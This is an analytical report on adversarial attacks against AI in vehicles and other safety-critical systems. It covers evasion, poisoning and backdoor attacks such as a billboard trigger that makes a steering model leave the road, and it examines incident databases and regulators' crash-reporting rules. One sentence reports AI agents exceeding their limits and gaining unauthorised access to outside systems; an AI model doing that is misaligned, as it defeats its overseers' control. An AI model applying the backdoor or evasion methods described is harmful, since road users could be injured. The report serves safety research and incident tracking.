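# Adversarial attacks on AI in safety-critical systems: incident records, threat models and vehicle testing

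## What counts as an attack, an incident and a threat model

An adversarial attack is a deliberate manipulation of an AI system's inputs, training data or model that makes the system err or leak information. The usual example is a stop sign with a few stickers on it, which a human driver still recognizes but an image-recognition model mistakes for another sign. Attacks matter most in safety-critical systems, whose failure can injure or kill people. This report focuses mainly on road vehicles because their cameras face public streets, which anyone can alter.

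Research on such attacks is plentiful, but records of real attacks are comparatively scarce. Jamshidiyan Tehrani, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *A Taxonomy of System-Level Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Autonomous Vehicles*, searched three scientific databases for work on attacks against autonomous vehicles and retrieved 9,748 papers from the seven years to January 2024. Their query was broad, and some of those papers concern radio links or sensor hardware and have nothing to do with AI, but the literature is still large. The biggest of the nine collections that Bieringer, McGregor and colleagues (2024) compare in *Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready* held more than 16,600 entries in July 2026, but these include ethical failures and uses of AI to attack something else, as well as attacks on AI. For vehicles, Fernández Llorca, Hamon and colleagues (2024) report in *Testing autonomous vehicles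 and AI* that observers generally attribute real-world failures of vision systems to accidents.

Driverless vehicles are already on the road. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) gives the robotaxi company's driverless mileage in its title. Engineers and regulators have to decide what such vehicles should withstand while few attacks are on record. The record may be sparse because hardly anyone wants to carry out these attacks, because they fail outside the laboratory, or because they succeed and are mistaken for ordinary malfunctions. Each explanation would call for different tests, and choosing among them requires some agreement on what an attack is and which part of a vehicle it acts on.

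### From sensors to steering

*The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026) describes the classical self-driving design as a chain of separate modules. Cameras, radar, lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses), satellite positioning and motion sensors collect raw data. A localisation module works out where the vehicle is on a map. Perception software finds and classifies nearby objects and estimates their speed, and prediction software forecasts where they will go over the next several seconds. A planning module chooses a safe and comfortable path, and a control module turns that path into commands for steering, throttle and brakes.

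When the vehicle approaches a stop sign, the camera records an image, the perception module detects the sign, the planning module produces a path that ends at the stop line, and the control module applies the brakes. If the perception module labels the sign as a yield sign instead, the vehicle may roll through the junction even if every later module works correctly. Engineers call the wrong label a component-level error and the missed stop a system-level error. A component-level error does not always cause a system-level one, because another module may provide the correct information or the vehicle may have to stop for another reason.

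Most of this chain now uses learned models, which get their behaviour from training data instead of hand-written rules. Fernández Llorca and colleagues judge that AI predominates in localisation, perception (in which they include prediction), planning and the vehicle's communication with people, and plays a smaller part in control. Attackers and researchers focus mostly on perception because it is the part most directly exposed to the outside world.

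Manufacturers have also begun to merge the modules. An end-to-end system is a model, trained as a whole, that turns sensor data into driving commands. According to Nebot and Berrio Perez, Tesla's Full Self-Driving V12 of 2024 replaced the entire stack, from camera input to actuation, with a single neural network. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a design between the modular and end-to-end approaches. One component fuses camera, lidar and radar data for fast reactions, a vision-language model interprets unusual scenes, and a decoder uses both to predict other road users and generate a path. A separate layer checks the path before the vehicle follows it. In Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), Waymo's vice president of onboard software argues that single end-to-end systems introduce risks. He has a commercial interest in this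 claim, and Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think* finds that the two companies' designs have much in common.

These choices affect what an attacker can achieve. Engineers can log and cross-check the explicit list of objects that a modular vehicle produces, but a pure end-to-end model has no such list, and an attacker can target its steering output directly. Extra sensors help against only some manipulations. Lidar measures shape and radar measures speed, but Waymo explains that cameras read street signs, so neither lidar nor radar will correct a misread sign, though a detailed map that already contains the sign might. Neither of Waymo's two accounts discusses deliberate attacks, so it is unclear how much its checking layer would help against them.

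It also matters who is responsible for the driving. The engineering body SAE International grades automation in levels. At levels 1 and 2, called driver assistance, a human must supervise and can still brake for the sign. At levels 3 to 5, called automated driving, the system does the driving.

### Evasion, poisoning and backdoors

*Machine Learning Security in Industry* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2022) gives a compact notation for the main kinds of attack. A model is a function *f* with adjustable parameters ω. Training adjusts ω so that *f*(X, ω) = Y, where X is the training inputs, such as pictures of signs, and Y is their correct labels. The developer hopes that *f*(Xₜ, ω) ≈ Yₜ will then hold for inputs Xₜ that were not used in training.

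In an evasion attack, the attacker leaves ω unchanged and replaces the new input Xₜ with an altered version Xₜ*, chosen so that *f*(Xₜ*, ω) ≠ Yₜ. The stickered stop sign is one example. Fernández Llorca and colleagues cite 2017 work by Evtimov and colleagues in which graffiti designed for a particular classifier caused it to give the wrong output.

In a poisoning attack, the attacker tampers with X or Y before training, so training produces the wrong ω. Jiang and colleagues showed in 2020 that poisoned data could lower the overall accuracy of traffic-sign recognition.

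A backdoor attack is a more selective form of poisoning, in which the model behaves normally until a chosen trigger appears. Liu and colleagues, in one of the papers that Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues summarise, trained a steering model to turn right whenever a certain pattern appeared on a billboard, and the vehicle left the road. The trigger need not be a picture at all: Wang and colleagues used a particular combination of speed and position of the attacker's own car. Fernández Llorca and colleagues consider backdoors the graver danger of the two, and their reasoning is persuasive. A generally poisoned model performs badly, so its developer will probably notice before selling it, whereas a backdoored model passes ordinary tests. (Some writers, Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues among them, use "poisoning" for both.)

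Other attacks extract information, such as training data or a copy of the model. Fernández Llorca and colleagues found no reports of either being extracted from vehicles.

Attacks of every type differ in how much the attacker knows. A white-box attacker knows the model's internals, including ω, and can calculate which change to the input will do most damage. A black-box attacker can only observe what the system does. Such an attacker can prepare the attack on a substitute model and hope that it transfers to the real one, though attacks that aim at one specific wrong answer transfer less well. Vehicle makers keep their models secret, so Fernández Llorca and colleagues expect real attackers to work black-box unless a model leaks. As evidence that this can happen, they cite an experiment in which researchers recovered a model by monitoring data on a type of internal hardware connection that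 vehicles also use. White-box results therefore describe something close to a worst case and do not predict what an attacker without inside knowledge could do.

### Weakness, demonstration, attack, accident

Discussions of this subject often confuse four things. A vulnerability is a weakness that somebody could exploit. A sign classifier that certain stickers can mislead is vulnerable as soon as its training ends, even if nobody ever finds those stickers. In a research demonstration, people exploit the weakness under controlled conditions to show that it exists. In an attack in the wild, someone exploits it in a deployed system, without permission and with the intent to disrupt that system. An accidental failure may produce the same misreading without anyone intending it, because of glare, snow, or a sticker put up to promote a band.

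Bieringer and colleagues point out that one vulnerability can lead to several incidents and that one incident can involve several vulnerabilities. A count of one is therefore a poor guide to the other. Counting papers has the same problem, since a thousand papers on misread signs might describe a handful of underlying weaknesses. Bieringer and colleagues also separate incidents with an attacker from those without, and reserve the term "AI security incident" for events that compromise an AI system and lead to harm.

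Accidents and attacks can be very hard to tell apart from outside. Grosse and colleagues surveyed 139 people who work with machine learning and asked whether anyone had circumvented their AI systems. Two replies concerned vehicles and described "image recognition errors leading to dangerous path planning". Both respondents doubted that anyone had caused the errors intentionally, but they could not be certain, even though they were presumably better placed to know than any outsider.

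Crash investigators face the same difficulty. Fernández Llorca and colleagues note that the relevant data may be spread across several devices, that investigators may need the manufacturer's help to extract it, and that forensic work on evasion attacks remains hard. Even a perfect log would contain only the image that reached the model, so investigators could not tell from it who marked the sign or why. A short list of known attacks is therefore weak evidence that few have happened. But it would be a worse mistake to treat unexplained failures as hidden attacks, because perception systems can fail for many ordinary reasons.

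### The parts of a threat model

A threat model describes who might attack a system, what they want, what they know and can reach, and what they can change. Without one, the claim that a vehicle "resists adversarial attacks" has no definite meaning. Here are the parts of a threat model for a single altered stop sign.

| Part | Question | One altered stop sign |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | What does the attacker want to happen? | A vehicle crosses the junction without stopping |
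| Knowledge | What does the attacker know about the system? | Black-box: the make of the vehicle, nothing about the model inside |
| Access | What can the attacker reach? | The face of one public sign; no access to the vehicle, its software or its training data |
| Means of change | What can the attacker alter, and by how much? | Marks on part of the sign, slight enough that people still read "stop" |

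A threat model needs to state what the attacker wants from both the AI model and the vehicle. If the attacker alters a stop sign, the attack is targeted if they want the AI model to give one specific wrong answer, such as "yield", and untargeted if they want any answer other than "stop". At the vehicle level, the attacker's goal is to keep the vehicle from stopping.

The means of change is the part researchers most often express mathematically. They limit the distance between the original image x and the altered image x*, usually measured with an L*p* norm. L₀ counts how many pixels differ, so a small L₀ limit permits a few strong marks, such as graffiti or stickers. L∞ is the largest change to any single pixel, max |xᵢ* − xᵢ|, so a small L∞ limit permits a faint alteration of the entire image. An L∞ limit suits an attacker who can edit the camera's output, which someone standing beside a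 sign cannot do. Fernández Llorca and colleagues report no scientific consensus on which measure suits autonomous cars, so two papers can both report success against "small" changes but define "small" differently.

Changing one entry in the table can change the whole problem. Yoon and colleagues, whose work is also in the taxonomy by Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues, assume that malware inside the system edits the camera image before the model receives it. An attacker with that much access may have simpler ways to cause a crash, and ordinary computer security becomes the first defence. The attacker's assumed goal needs similar scrutiny. Someone who only wants cars to run the junction could take the sign down. That would be deliberate interference, a wider category that includes crude acts requiring no knowledge of AI. Anyone proposing a threat model built around stickers should explain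 why the attacker would go to the extra trouble.

### Four levels of concreteness

Fernández Llorca and colleagues propose a scale for how closely a piece of evidence reflects the conditions of a vehicle in traffic, and give the examples below.

| Level | Where the weakness has appeared | Example |
|---|---|---|
| I | In an algorithm of a kind used in vehicles, on an unrelated task | Face detection |
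| II | In such an algorithm, on a driving task | Graffiti that makes a classifier misread a sign |
| III | In a vehicle or similar testbed, under safe conditions | Altered traffic signs that fooled a real car |
| IV | In a vehicle on the road | A Tesla's collision with a truck, "cause probably benign" |

The levels are not stages that a weakness must pass through in turn; one could turn up first on a public road.

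The authors then sort a selection of published work into two tables, one for evasion and one for poisoning and backdoors. Nine of the thirteen rows are at level II. The two at level III are the altered signs, from a 2019 paper by Morgulis and colleagues, and a backdoor in a lane-detection system that Han and colleagues tried on a small testbed vehicle in 2022. One row, for the two doubtful replies from the survey by Grosse and colleagues, spans levels III and IV. Only the Tesla crash is at level IV outright. The authors judge the cases in these last two rows to be benign or probably benign, so every known attack in the tables is at level II or III.

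Their wording of level IV is somewhat ambiguous. The main definition requires only a reported vulnerability affecting a vehicle on the road, so an accident could qualify, but the caption to their diagram of the levels requires an exploit that somebody has used on such a vehicle. By that stricter standard, their tables contain no level IV entries.

The scale also grades experiments by their setting, regardless of how far the error spread through the system. It puts the backdoor that Wang and colleagues triggered by speed and position at level II, along with experiments that only produced a wrong image label. Yet Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues class that backdoor as a system-level attack because it made the controlled vehicle hit the one in front. Level II also covers models that manufacturers might use, but few outsiders know which ones they do use.

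Finally, the tables are selective and becoming dated. Fernández Llorca et al. (2025) left both unchanged in the peer-reviewed version, with no entry later than 2022.

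## What AI incident databases record

Fernández Llorca and colleagues chose the examples in their tables by hand, so the lack of a confirmed attack on a vehicle in traffic might only reflect where they looked. Incident databases are much broader. They collect events from every field in which AI systems have harmed people or nearly done so, and some also include weaknesses that have harmed nobody. A researcher could reasonably expect them to include any publicly known car crash caused by an adversarial attack. If a search finds none, the strength of that evidence depends on how events get into the databases and what their editors leave out.

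### How an event becomes an entry

The AI Incident Database (AIID), a non-profit project launched in 2020, invites anyone to submit an event, even if they doubt that it qualifies. They submit a link to a published document, such as a news article or court filing, which the editors store as a "report". An editor then attaches the report to an existing incident, opens a new incident, or decides that it describes no incident. One incident can have many reports. *Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents* (McGregor, 2020), the database's founding paper, mentions 18 reports on the crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX 8 airliner, all under one incident number.

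*Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) lists five things for editors to check: whether there is a specific event, whether there is an identifiable AI system, whether that system helped to cause the event, whether somebody suffered harm or came close to it, and whether at least one source supports the essentials. To judge cause, editors consider whether the same harm would probably have happened without the AI. They prefer official documents, such as a regulator's notice or a company's own disclosure, then independent journalism, and they accept a social-media post when there is no better evidence. Alleged harm can count, since the editors do not investigate events themselves.

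These rules count an event as "near harm" only if the AI system started a chain of events that could readily have hurt someone and something outside the system stopped it. A robot that moves dangerously until a worker cuts the power qualifies, but one that detects its own fault and shuts down usually does not. Likewise, if a marked stop sign fooled a car's camera but another part of the same car applied the brakes, editors would probably not count that as an incident, even though the attacker got past one layer of defence.

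The incident list also excludes research demonstrations. Editors file a hazard or vulnerability that has not led to a harmful event as an "issue". A security weakness becomes an incident when attackers use it or when a real target comes credibly close to harm, and even a failed attempt can count. These rules exclude most of the experimental literature, so the AIID should contain far fewer attacks than research journals do.

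Editors tag each incident with the AI's developer, its deployer, the harmed parties and the systems involved. None of these fields is specifically for attackers. Atherton and McGregor include attackers among the possible deployers, alongside employers and hospitals. The deployer label suits a scammer who uses a voice-cloning tool but is awkward for someone who tampers with another person's car, and a search by field will not easily separate the two.

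The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, which is much larger than the AIID. The monitor's "hazards" correspond roughly to the AIID's issues. According to Anti-Corruption Report's *From CEO Deepfakes to AI Slop, AI Incident Tracking Ramps Up*, the monitor is mostly automated and was adding about 330 incident reports a month when the AIID held 1,140 incidents. It draws on the media and research papers, so an event can enter without anybody submitting it.

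Two other collections focus on weaknesses and techniques. The AI Vulnerability Database (AVID) is inspired by Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), the standard public catalogue of software flaws. Bieringer and colleagues cite AVID entries on malicious software components and on malware that got past an AI detector. ATLAS, from the American non-profit MITRE, catalogues techniques for attacking AI systems and includes case studies. Both collections draw on research papers as well as the press, so the number of entries in either one doesn't measure harm.

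MITRE also runs a scheme through which companies can confidentially report tampering with their models and other malicious acts. A car maker could report an attack there without publicity, which makes the scheme potentially the most useful of the five for this subject. However, outsiders cannot read the reports, and Bieringer and colleagues do not include the scheme in their count of entries.

### How large the collections are

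The table gives the six largest or most relevant of the nine collections that Bieringer and colleagues compare.

| Collection | Entries, July 2026 | What it holds | Where entries come from |
|---|---|---|---|
| OECD monitor | Over 16,600 | Ethical failures, security incidents, attacks on AI and harmful uses of AI | Media and research papers |
| Huntr | Over 2,300 | Reproducible security flaws | Registered users |
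| AI Risk Database | Over 2,000 | Reproducible AI security flaws | Registered users |
| AVID | Over 1,500 | Same mixture as the OECD monitor, with links to CVE | Media and research papers |
| AIID | Over 1,500 | Same mixture as the OECD monitor | Media and research papers, through submitted links |
| MITRE ATLAS case studies | 31 | Same mixture as the OECD monitor, with links to CVE | Media and research papers |

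The other three are a database of political deepfakes, a list of language-model vulnerabilities and a set of 32 incidents from practitioners.

Adding these numbers together would be meaningless. The OECD monitor and the AIID index similar public reports, so one widely covered crash may appear in both, while a flaw listed in the AI Risk Database may never have affected anyone. The OECD monitor is about eleven times the size of the AIID, probably in large part because it is mostly automated while the AIID depends on human editors. The size of a collection therefore doesn't show how many attacks it contains.

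### How many entries are attacks

*The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (Hoffmann, 2025), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, describes three intentional and three unintentional routes to harm. The intentional routes are attacks that make an AI system err, misuse of a working system (as when a scammer uses one to deceive people), and systems built to cause harm. The unintentional routes are an AI failure, a human supervisor's failure to correct the AI, and a system that works as designed but does damage in the setting where it is installed.

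Hoffmann applied these categories to a random sample of 200 AIID incidents. AI failures were the most common category, with 89 incidents, and most of the sample involved no intent to harm. In 48 intentional cases, she could not determine whether somebody had misused an ordinary AI model or built one to cause harm.

She found that most attacks on AI systems in the AIID took place in experiments and led to no real-world harm. In the harmful cases, the attacker was often a chatbot user who worded requests to get around the model's safeguards, which is called jailbreaking. Jailbreaking requires only a keyboard and has little in common with altering what a moving car's sensors detect.

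The MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker* sorts AIID incidents by type of risk, and at one count it put 35% of them under "malicious actors". Of those 426 incidents, 329 were fraud, scams and targeted manipulation, in which criminals used AI against people. Reading the 35% as the share of attacks on AI would therefore greatly overstate how common such attacks are.

The narrower label "Privacy & Security" is a closer match for attacks. A page of the AI Incident Database that applies the same MIT categories to 988 incidents puts 76 of them, or just under 8%, under this label. The label also covers leaks of personal information and vulnerabilities, so it includes at most 76 attacks, and probably fewer. The total number of attacks could still be higher, because jailbreaks may be classified under other labels. Another 253 incidents are labelled "lack of capability or robustness". A car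 misreading a sign would most naturally be classified this way unless someone had identified an attacker, so any unrecognised attacks on perception are likely to be in this group.

Cases in which AI systems exceed their instructions also need to be separated from security incidents of the kind studied in *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026), in which somebody attacks the AI. The paper mentions recent cases at OpenAI and Anthropic in which AI agents, systems that pursue a goal through many steps with little supervision, went beyond their intended limits and gained unauthorised access to outside systems. On attacks against AI, Pustozerova and colleagues find an extensive research literature but "relatively few documented operational incidents".

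The boundary between attack and misuse is not always clear. Hoffmann describes a campaign in which antisemitic groups labelled pictures of portable ovens so that Google's image search would return them for an innocent-sounding query. She classes this as misuse, but Bieringer and colleagues list search-engine poisoning from the AIID among real attacks on AI. Both classifications are defensible, since the groups manipulated the system's input to get a harmful output but did not break into anything. Such decisions will affect counts of attacks, especially while there are few confirmed cases.

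### What the vehicle entries show

Hoffmann's examples of attacks on AI in vehicles are experiments on Tesla's Autopilot, which showed that attackers could make the car accelerate and veer into the oncoming lane. Her source for the acceleration is a 2020 *MIT Technology Review* article, "Hackers Can Trick a Tesla Into Accelerating by 50 Miles Per Hour". Her notes lead to a stored report in the AIID rather than to a numbered incident, which would fit the editors' practice of filing demonstrations as issues.

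The ordinary vehicle incidents look quite different. Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, in *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, reviewed more than 750 AIID incidents to find out what makes them hard to record. They cite four that involve automated or assisted driving:

- Incident 8 concerns Uber's autonomous cars running red lights. It is in the database as near harm.
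- Incident 145 concerns a Tesla whose Autopilot mistook the moon for a yellow traffic light.
- Incident 434 is a pile-up in a tunnel after a Tesla braked suddenly, allegedly in self-driving mode.
- Incident 711 is a federal investigation of Autopilot that followed more than a dozen fatal accidents.

Paeth and colleagues mention no attacker in any of the four. The moon caused the kind of error that an evasion attack on a camera is meant to cause, but the explanation was harmless and apparently easy to find. The sudden braking in the tunnel is harder to interpret from the outside.

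Paeth and colleagues refer to incident 145 as a misidentified stop sign, although its title is about the moon and a traffic light. A researcher collecting stop-sign failures from the literature could easily include it by mistake.

In an older entry, incident 36, a face-recognition system in China publicly shamed a woman for jaywalking because her picture was in an advertisement on the side of a bus. McGregor suggests that engineers of self-driving cars should learn from the case and include such images in their safety tests. The advertisement was not meant to deceive a camera, but an attacker could use a printed picture in much the same way, so one test could cover both the accident and the attack.

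Neither Hoffmann nor Paeth and colleagues identify a malicious attack on the AI of a vehicle in ordinary use. They did not set out to search every vehicle entry, so the AIID may still contain one. A high count of vehicle incidents is therefore not evidence that people are attacking vehicles.

### Aircraft, medicine and industrial control

The best-known aircraft entry is incident 3, on the Boeing crashes. McGregor notes that people disagree about how much technology and human factors each contributed to the crashes. He does not mention an attack as a possible cause. He contrasts the AIID with aviation's existing database, which combines flight data with expert investigators' findings and covers both accidents and less serious events that made an accident much more likely. Aviation is therefore better placed than most industries to notice an attack, and evidence of one is more likely to appear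 in an investigator's report than in a press article.

The medical entries that Hoffmann discusses concern software that allocates care. An algorithm in Arkansas calculated how many hours of home care people with disabilities should receive, and it mishandled conditions such as diabetes and cerebral palsy. The errors affected more than 19% of those in the programme. Neither the agency nor the supplier found them until a lawsuit forced an inspection. Another entry concerns NarxCare, a score for the risk of opioid misuse that made doctors reluctant to prescribe painkillers to patients who needed them. No attacker was involved in either case. But the Arkansas errors lasted despite constant complaints, even though nobody was trying to hide them, so deliberate and subtle manipulation of medical software might well last longer.

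Hoffmann, McGregor, and Paeth and colleagues give no example of an attack on an AI-based medical device or on AI that controls industrial machinery. They chose their cases to illustrate other points and did not survey these fields, so the omission is very weak evidence that no such attack has happened. An attack that disrupted a power station or a water supply would clearly fall within the scope of these databases. Bieringer and colleagues list disruption of critical infrastructure as one of the harms that make an event an AI security incident.

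### How the record gets distorted

Most of the nine collections rely on published articles rather than first-hand reports from the organisations involved. Hoffmann warns that the AIID has the same biases as the press and over-represents events that attract attention or suit a current debate. A proven attack on a robotaxi would attract attention, so it is unlikely that one became public and never reached the database. But if the operator mistook the attack for a malfunction, or kept quiet about it, journalists had nothing to report. The databases are therefore reasonable evidence that no spectacular, publicly confirmed attack has occurred, but poor evidence about less visible attacks.

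Bieringer and colleagues expect this reliance on the press to lessen as laws make reporting compulsory. According to Pustozerova and colleagues, the European Union's AI Act, for example, has required reports of serious incidents with high-risk AI since August 2026, but the EU has postponed the main requirements for such systems to December 2027 and August 2028.

Press reports also leave out technical detail. Paeth and colleagues point to accidents involving the same vehicle model and driving system whose causes may differ, but no report contains enough information to tell them apart. Editors and investigators then group the accidents together. Incident 711 covers more than a dozen fatal accidents in a single entry, so there can be far fewer entries than crashes. A crash with an unusual cause would be hard to find in that group.

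Mandatory reporting would not fully solve this. Paeth and colleagues explain that even the developer may lack the facts, because its logs did not capture enough or somebody destroyed or corrupted them. Establishing the cause is also difficult in principle, because it requires judging what would have happened if the AI had behaved differently. One classification scheme attached to the AIID addresses this problem by having annotators mark each technical cause as "known" or "potential", but at the time of the study they had applied it to only 188 of more than 750 incidents.

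Language models now do much of the labelling that people have not had time to do. An automated pipeline labels the incidents in MIT's tracker by reading the AIID's reports, and the MIT AI Risk Repository advises users to treat patterns in these labels as indicative. According to the repository, the pipeline agrees with expert consensus about as well as two human experts agree with each other, but the article supporting this claim had not yet been published.

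Even a good classifier can overcount rare events. Suppose that 10 of the 988 labelled incidents were attacks on AI systems, and that the pipeline wrongly applied that label to 2% of the other 978. It would add about 20 false attacks to the 10 real ones. The same error rate would hardly matter for a common category such as fraud. To count attacks on vehicles, which would be rarer still, a person needs to read every candidate entry and its sources.

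### A stricter definition of a security incident

Bieringer and colleagues designed a reporting scheme specifically for attacks on AI. Their definition of an AI security incident has two parts. The event must affect the confidentiality, integrity or availability of an AI system. Confidentiality means that unauthorised people cannot obtain information, integrity that the information is accurate and complete, and availability that authorised users can use the system when they need it. The event must also lead to at least one of four kinds of harm:

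- injury or damage to people's health;
- disruption of critical infrastructure;
- violations of human rights, or of laws that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights;
- harm to property, communities or the environment.

A misread stop sign affects integrity because the label is inaccurate, but it becomes a security incident only if harm follows. The AIID also includes near harm, so the two sets of rules can classify the same event differently. The table applies both to five variants of the altered stop sign.

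| Event | AIID rules | Definition of Bieringer and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers make a car misread a sign on a closed track | Issue | Vulnerability, no incident |
| A marked sign fools the camera on a public road, but another part of the car applies the brakes | Probably no incident | Vulnerability, no incident |
| The car crosses the junction and a cyclist swerves out of its way | Incident, as near harm | Vulnerability, no incident |
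| The car hits the cyclist and investigators find the marks | Incident | Incident, with evidence of an attacker |
| The car hits the cyclist and nobody examines the sign | Incident, probably classed as an AI failure | Incident by the wording, with no evidence of an attacker |

The last row shows a weakness in the definition, which does not require an attacker. A crash caused by glare would also qualify, because the system produced inaccurate information and someone was hurt. Bieringer and colleagues plainly intend to exclude such accidents, and they ask on their form whether there is evidence that somebody caused the incident on purpose. Only the answer to that question separates attacks from malfunctions, and it is the answer that the person filling in the form is least likely to have.

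Requiring harm keeps thousands of laboratory results from swamping the record and directs attention to events with consequences. But it also excludes the events in the third row, which is a serious loss for road safety. McGregor's account of aviation suggests that near misses are worth recording because they reveal a danger before it kills anyone, and the same reasoning applies when an attacker sends a car through a junction without causing harm.

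The scheme partly makes up for this by keeping separate but linked records for vulnerabilities and incidents. A vulnerability record describes the model and its version, its intended use, the origin of its data, parameters and code, and the possible attack. An incident record covers what the system was doing at the time, who had access to it, which safeguards were in place and what harm resulted. If several car makers had bought the same sign-recognition model, one vulnerability record could warn all of them, and each crash would have its own incident record. The results in the first three rows would still be recorded as vulnerabilities, though readers could not tell from that label alone that one of them had nearly injured somebody.

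To develop the scheme, Bieringer and colleagues held calls with twelve experts in 2024, and two of the authors then tried it on 16 incidents and revised the questions. Next, three of the authors independently tagged five incidents from existing databases. They measured agreement with the Jaccard index, which divides the number of tags that two people share by the number of different tags that they used between them:

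J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

A value of 1 means identical tags and 0 means none in common. Values averaged 0.71 and ranged from 0.65 to 0.78. ChatGPT's agreement with the human coders was lower, at around 0.55, and the authors recommend language models only as an aid to human annotators. MIT's claim of near-human agreement is more favourable but does not contradict this result, because the two groups used different categories and measures.

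An average of 0.71 is encouraging, but the test covered only five incidents, and the coders had helped write the questions. Engineers at a car company using the form for the first time would probably agree less often. The coders disagreed most about the type of harm, and they also found it hard to decide whether an incident could affect other AI systems. A car maker would need to know this before deciding whether to recall one model or several.

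Bieringer and colleagues report that ETSI, a European standards organisation, selected their scheme in late 2025 as the basis for a standard on exchanging security information. The standard's status is uncertain, because they call it established in one place and elsewhere discuss what could follow "if" ETSI accepts the scheme. Early users found the form bureaucratic and said that a reporter might not have some of the requested information, or a company might not want to share it.

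The scheme is also hard to apply to vehicles because, its authors state, it does not yet cover AI systems with several models or components. Cars that use separate models for perception, prediction and planning are such systems, even though one of the form's sample answers is a pedestrian whom the AI failed to detect. Until the authors finish the extension they are working on, an investigator could use the form to describe the perception model that an attacker fooled, but would have no standard way to record how the error spread to the car's other components.

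## What vehicle reports and known cases of interference show

Car makers and robotaxi operators can ignore a voluntary database, but regulators require them to report certain events. These companies also have the vehicles' recordings, so their reports could reveal attacks that never reach the press. Whether they do depends on which events companies must report and what details they must include.

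### Federal crash reports in the United States

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American road-safety regulator, has collected crash reports on automated vehicles since 2021. The current rules are in its *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025). A company has to report a crash only if the vehicle was involved in it on a public road and the vehicle's automation was engaged at any time from 30 seconds before the crash until it ended. The order covers automated driving and Level 2 driver assistance, which can control steering and speed together, but not Level 1 systems, which control only one of the two. The reporting deadline depends on the outcome of the crash.

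| Outcome of the crash | Automated driving | Level 2 driver assistance |
|---|---|---|
| Death, transport to hospital, an airbag deployment, or a pedestrian, cyclist or similar road user struck | Report within five days | Report within five days |
| A vehicle towed away | Report within five days | No report |
| Damage likely to exceed $1,000 | Report the following month | No report |
| Less damage, but the vehicle crashed alone or struck something | Report the following month | No report |
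| No impact | No report | No report |

The last row matters most for attacks. If somebody alters a stop sign and a robotaxi crosses the junction without hitting anything, the company does not have to report it to NHTSA, even if the vehicle nearly hit a cyclist. The definition of a crash is otherwise broad and includes collisions that the vehicle contributed to without making contact. A false obstacle that made a robotaxi brake could therefore lead to a report if the cars behind it collided and the outcome was serious enough.

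Companies have to report an alleged crash before they have verified it, and NHTSA wants these reports while the evidence is fresh, so the first version may leave out much of what happened. According to NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, a company has to update its report when it receives new information but doesn't have to look for more. The duty to update therefore doesn't require anyone to return to the crash site and check road signs for tampering.

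NHTSA's *Standing General Order 2021-01 Incident Report* (2025) defines the fields of the form that companies used before the 2025 amendment shortened it, including the type of road, its surface, the lighting, the weather and what the vehicle hit. The field that comes closest to recording an attack describes the roadway. Companies can choose "Missing / Degraded Markings" there if lane markings were missing, worn or otherwise altered. This choice would cover both false lane lines painted by an attacker and lines worn away by traffic. The field has no choice for an altered sign or traffic light, so a company would have to select "Other" and explain the alteration in the written narrative.

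The narrative is therefore where a company is most likely to mention an attack. It is also one of three fields that the company can ask NHTSA to keep confidential. The other two are the version of the automation and whether the vehicle was operating within the conditions it was designed for. NHTSA would still read the full narrative, but the public might see it only in redacted form.

An outside researcher could look for clusters of similar failures. An altered road sign would affect many vehicles that passed it, so several such failures at one junction in one week would be suspicious. But NHTSA publishes only the month of each crash, and it may withhold the address and coordinates to protect people's identities. NHTSA could search for clusters itself, but it would find only those that caused reportable crashes, and an attacker's first few successes might cause none.

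When NHTSA sought to renew the programme in 2026, several organisations asked it to widen the order. In *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), the agency declined to require reports of near misses, details of traffic-signal timing or independent verification. It argued that near-miss reports would burden companies and that verification would delay the information. Signal timing would help an investigator tell whether a vehicle had misread a light or the light itself had behaved strangely. NHTSA can request this data in a follow-up investigation, but someone would first have to suspect that the light played a part.

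NHTSA expects about 9,574 submissions a year from some 110 companies, including 445 updates to earlier reports. It describes the order as an early-warning mechanism for safety defects. The design suits that purpose because a defect tends to recur across a vehicle model, so NHTSA can detect it from many brief reports. But an attack on one sign may happen only once, and NHTSA probably could not distinguish the resulting crash from others using a brief report.

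The record is weakest for privately owned cars with driver assistance. NHTSA warns that many of these cars record little data about the automation and that some cannot send it to the manufacturer. The manufacturer may learn of a crash only if the owner complains, and the owner may not mention that the system was on. A manufacturer with good telemetry can therefore report more crashes than a competitor whose cars are no safer. Readers would learn little about defects, and even less about attacks, by comparing the two companies' totals.

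### California's broader requirements

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which regulates automated vehicles in the state, adopted new rules on 28 April 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *California Department of Motor Vehicles autonomous vehicle regulations*. The DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* lists what companies now have to report: system failures, immobilised vehicles, hard braking, collisions and miles travelled. These reports are far more useful for detecting interference than crash reports alone, because most ways of disrupting a robotaxi would make it stop or brake without causing a crash.

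One change, however, narrows what companies must report. California used to require test companies to report every "disengagement", meaning any time the automated mode was switched off, even as a precaution. California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* explains that the new rules require a report only when a test driver takes over in response to a system failure, defined as a malfunction or degradation that prevents the system from driving reliably. The old reports included many routine interventions, and the department wanted to concentrate on those relevant to safety. But if a test driver brakes because the vehicle has not reacted to a marked stop sign, the company could argue that nothing malfunctioned, since the hardware works and the software is running as its developers wrote it. It could equally call the missed sign a degradation. The old rule would have required a report in either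 case.

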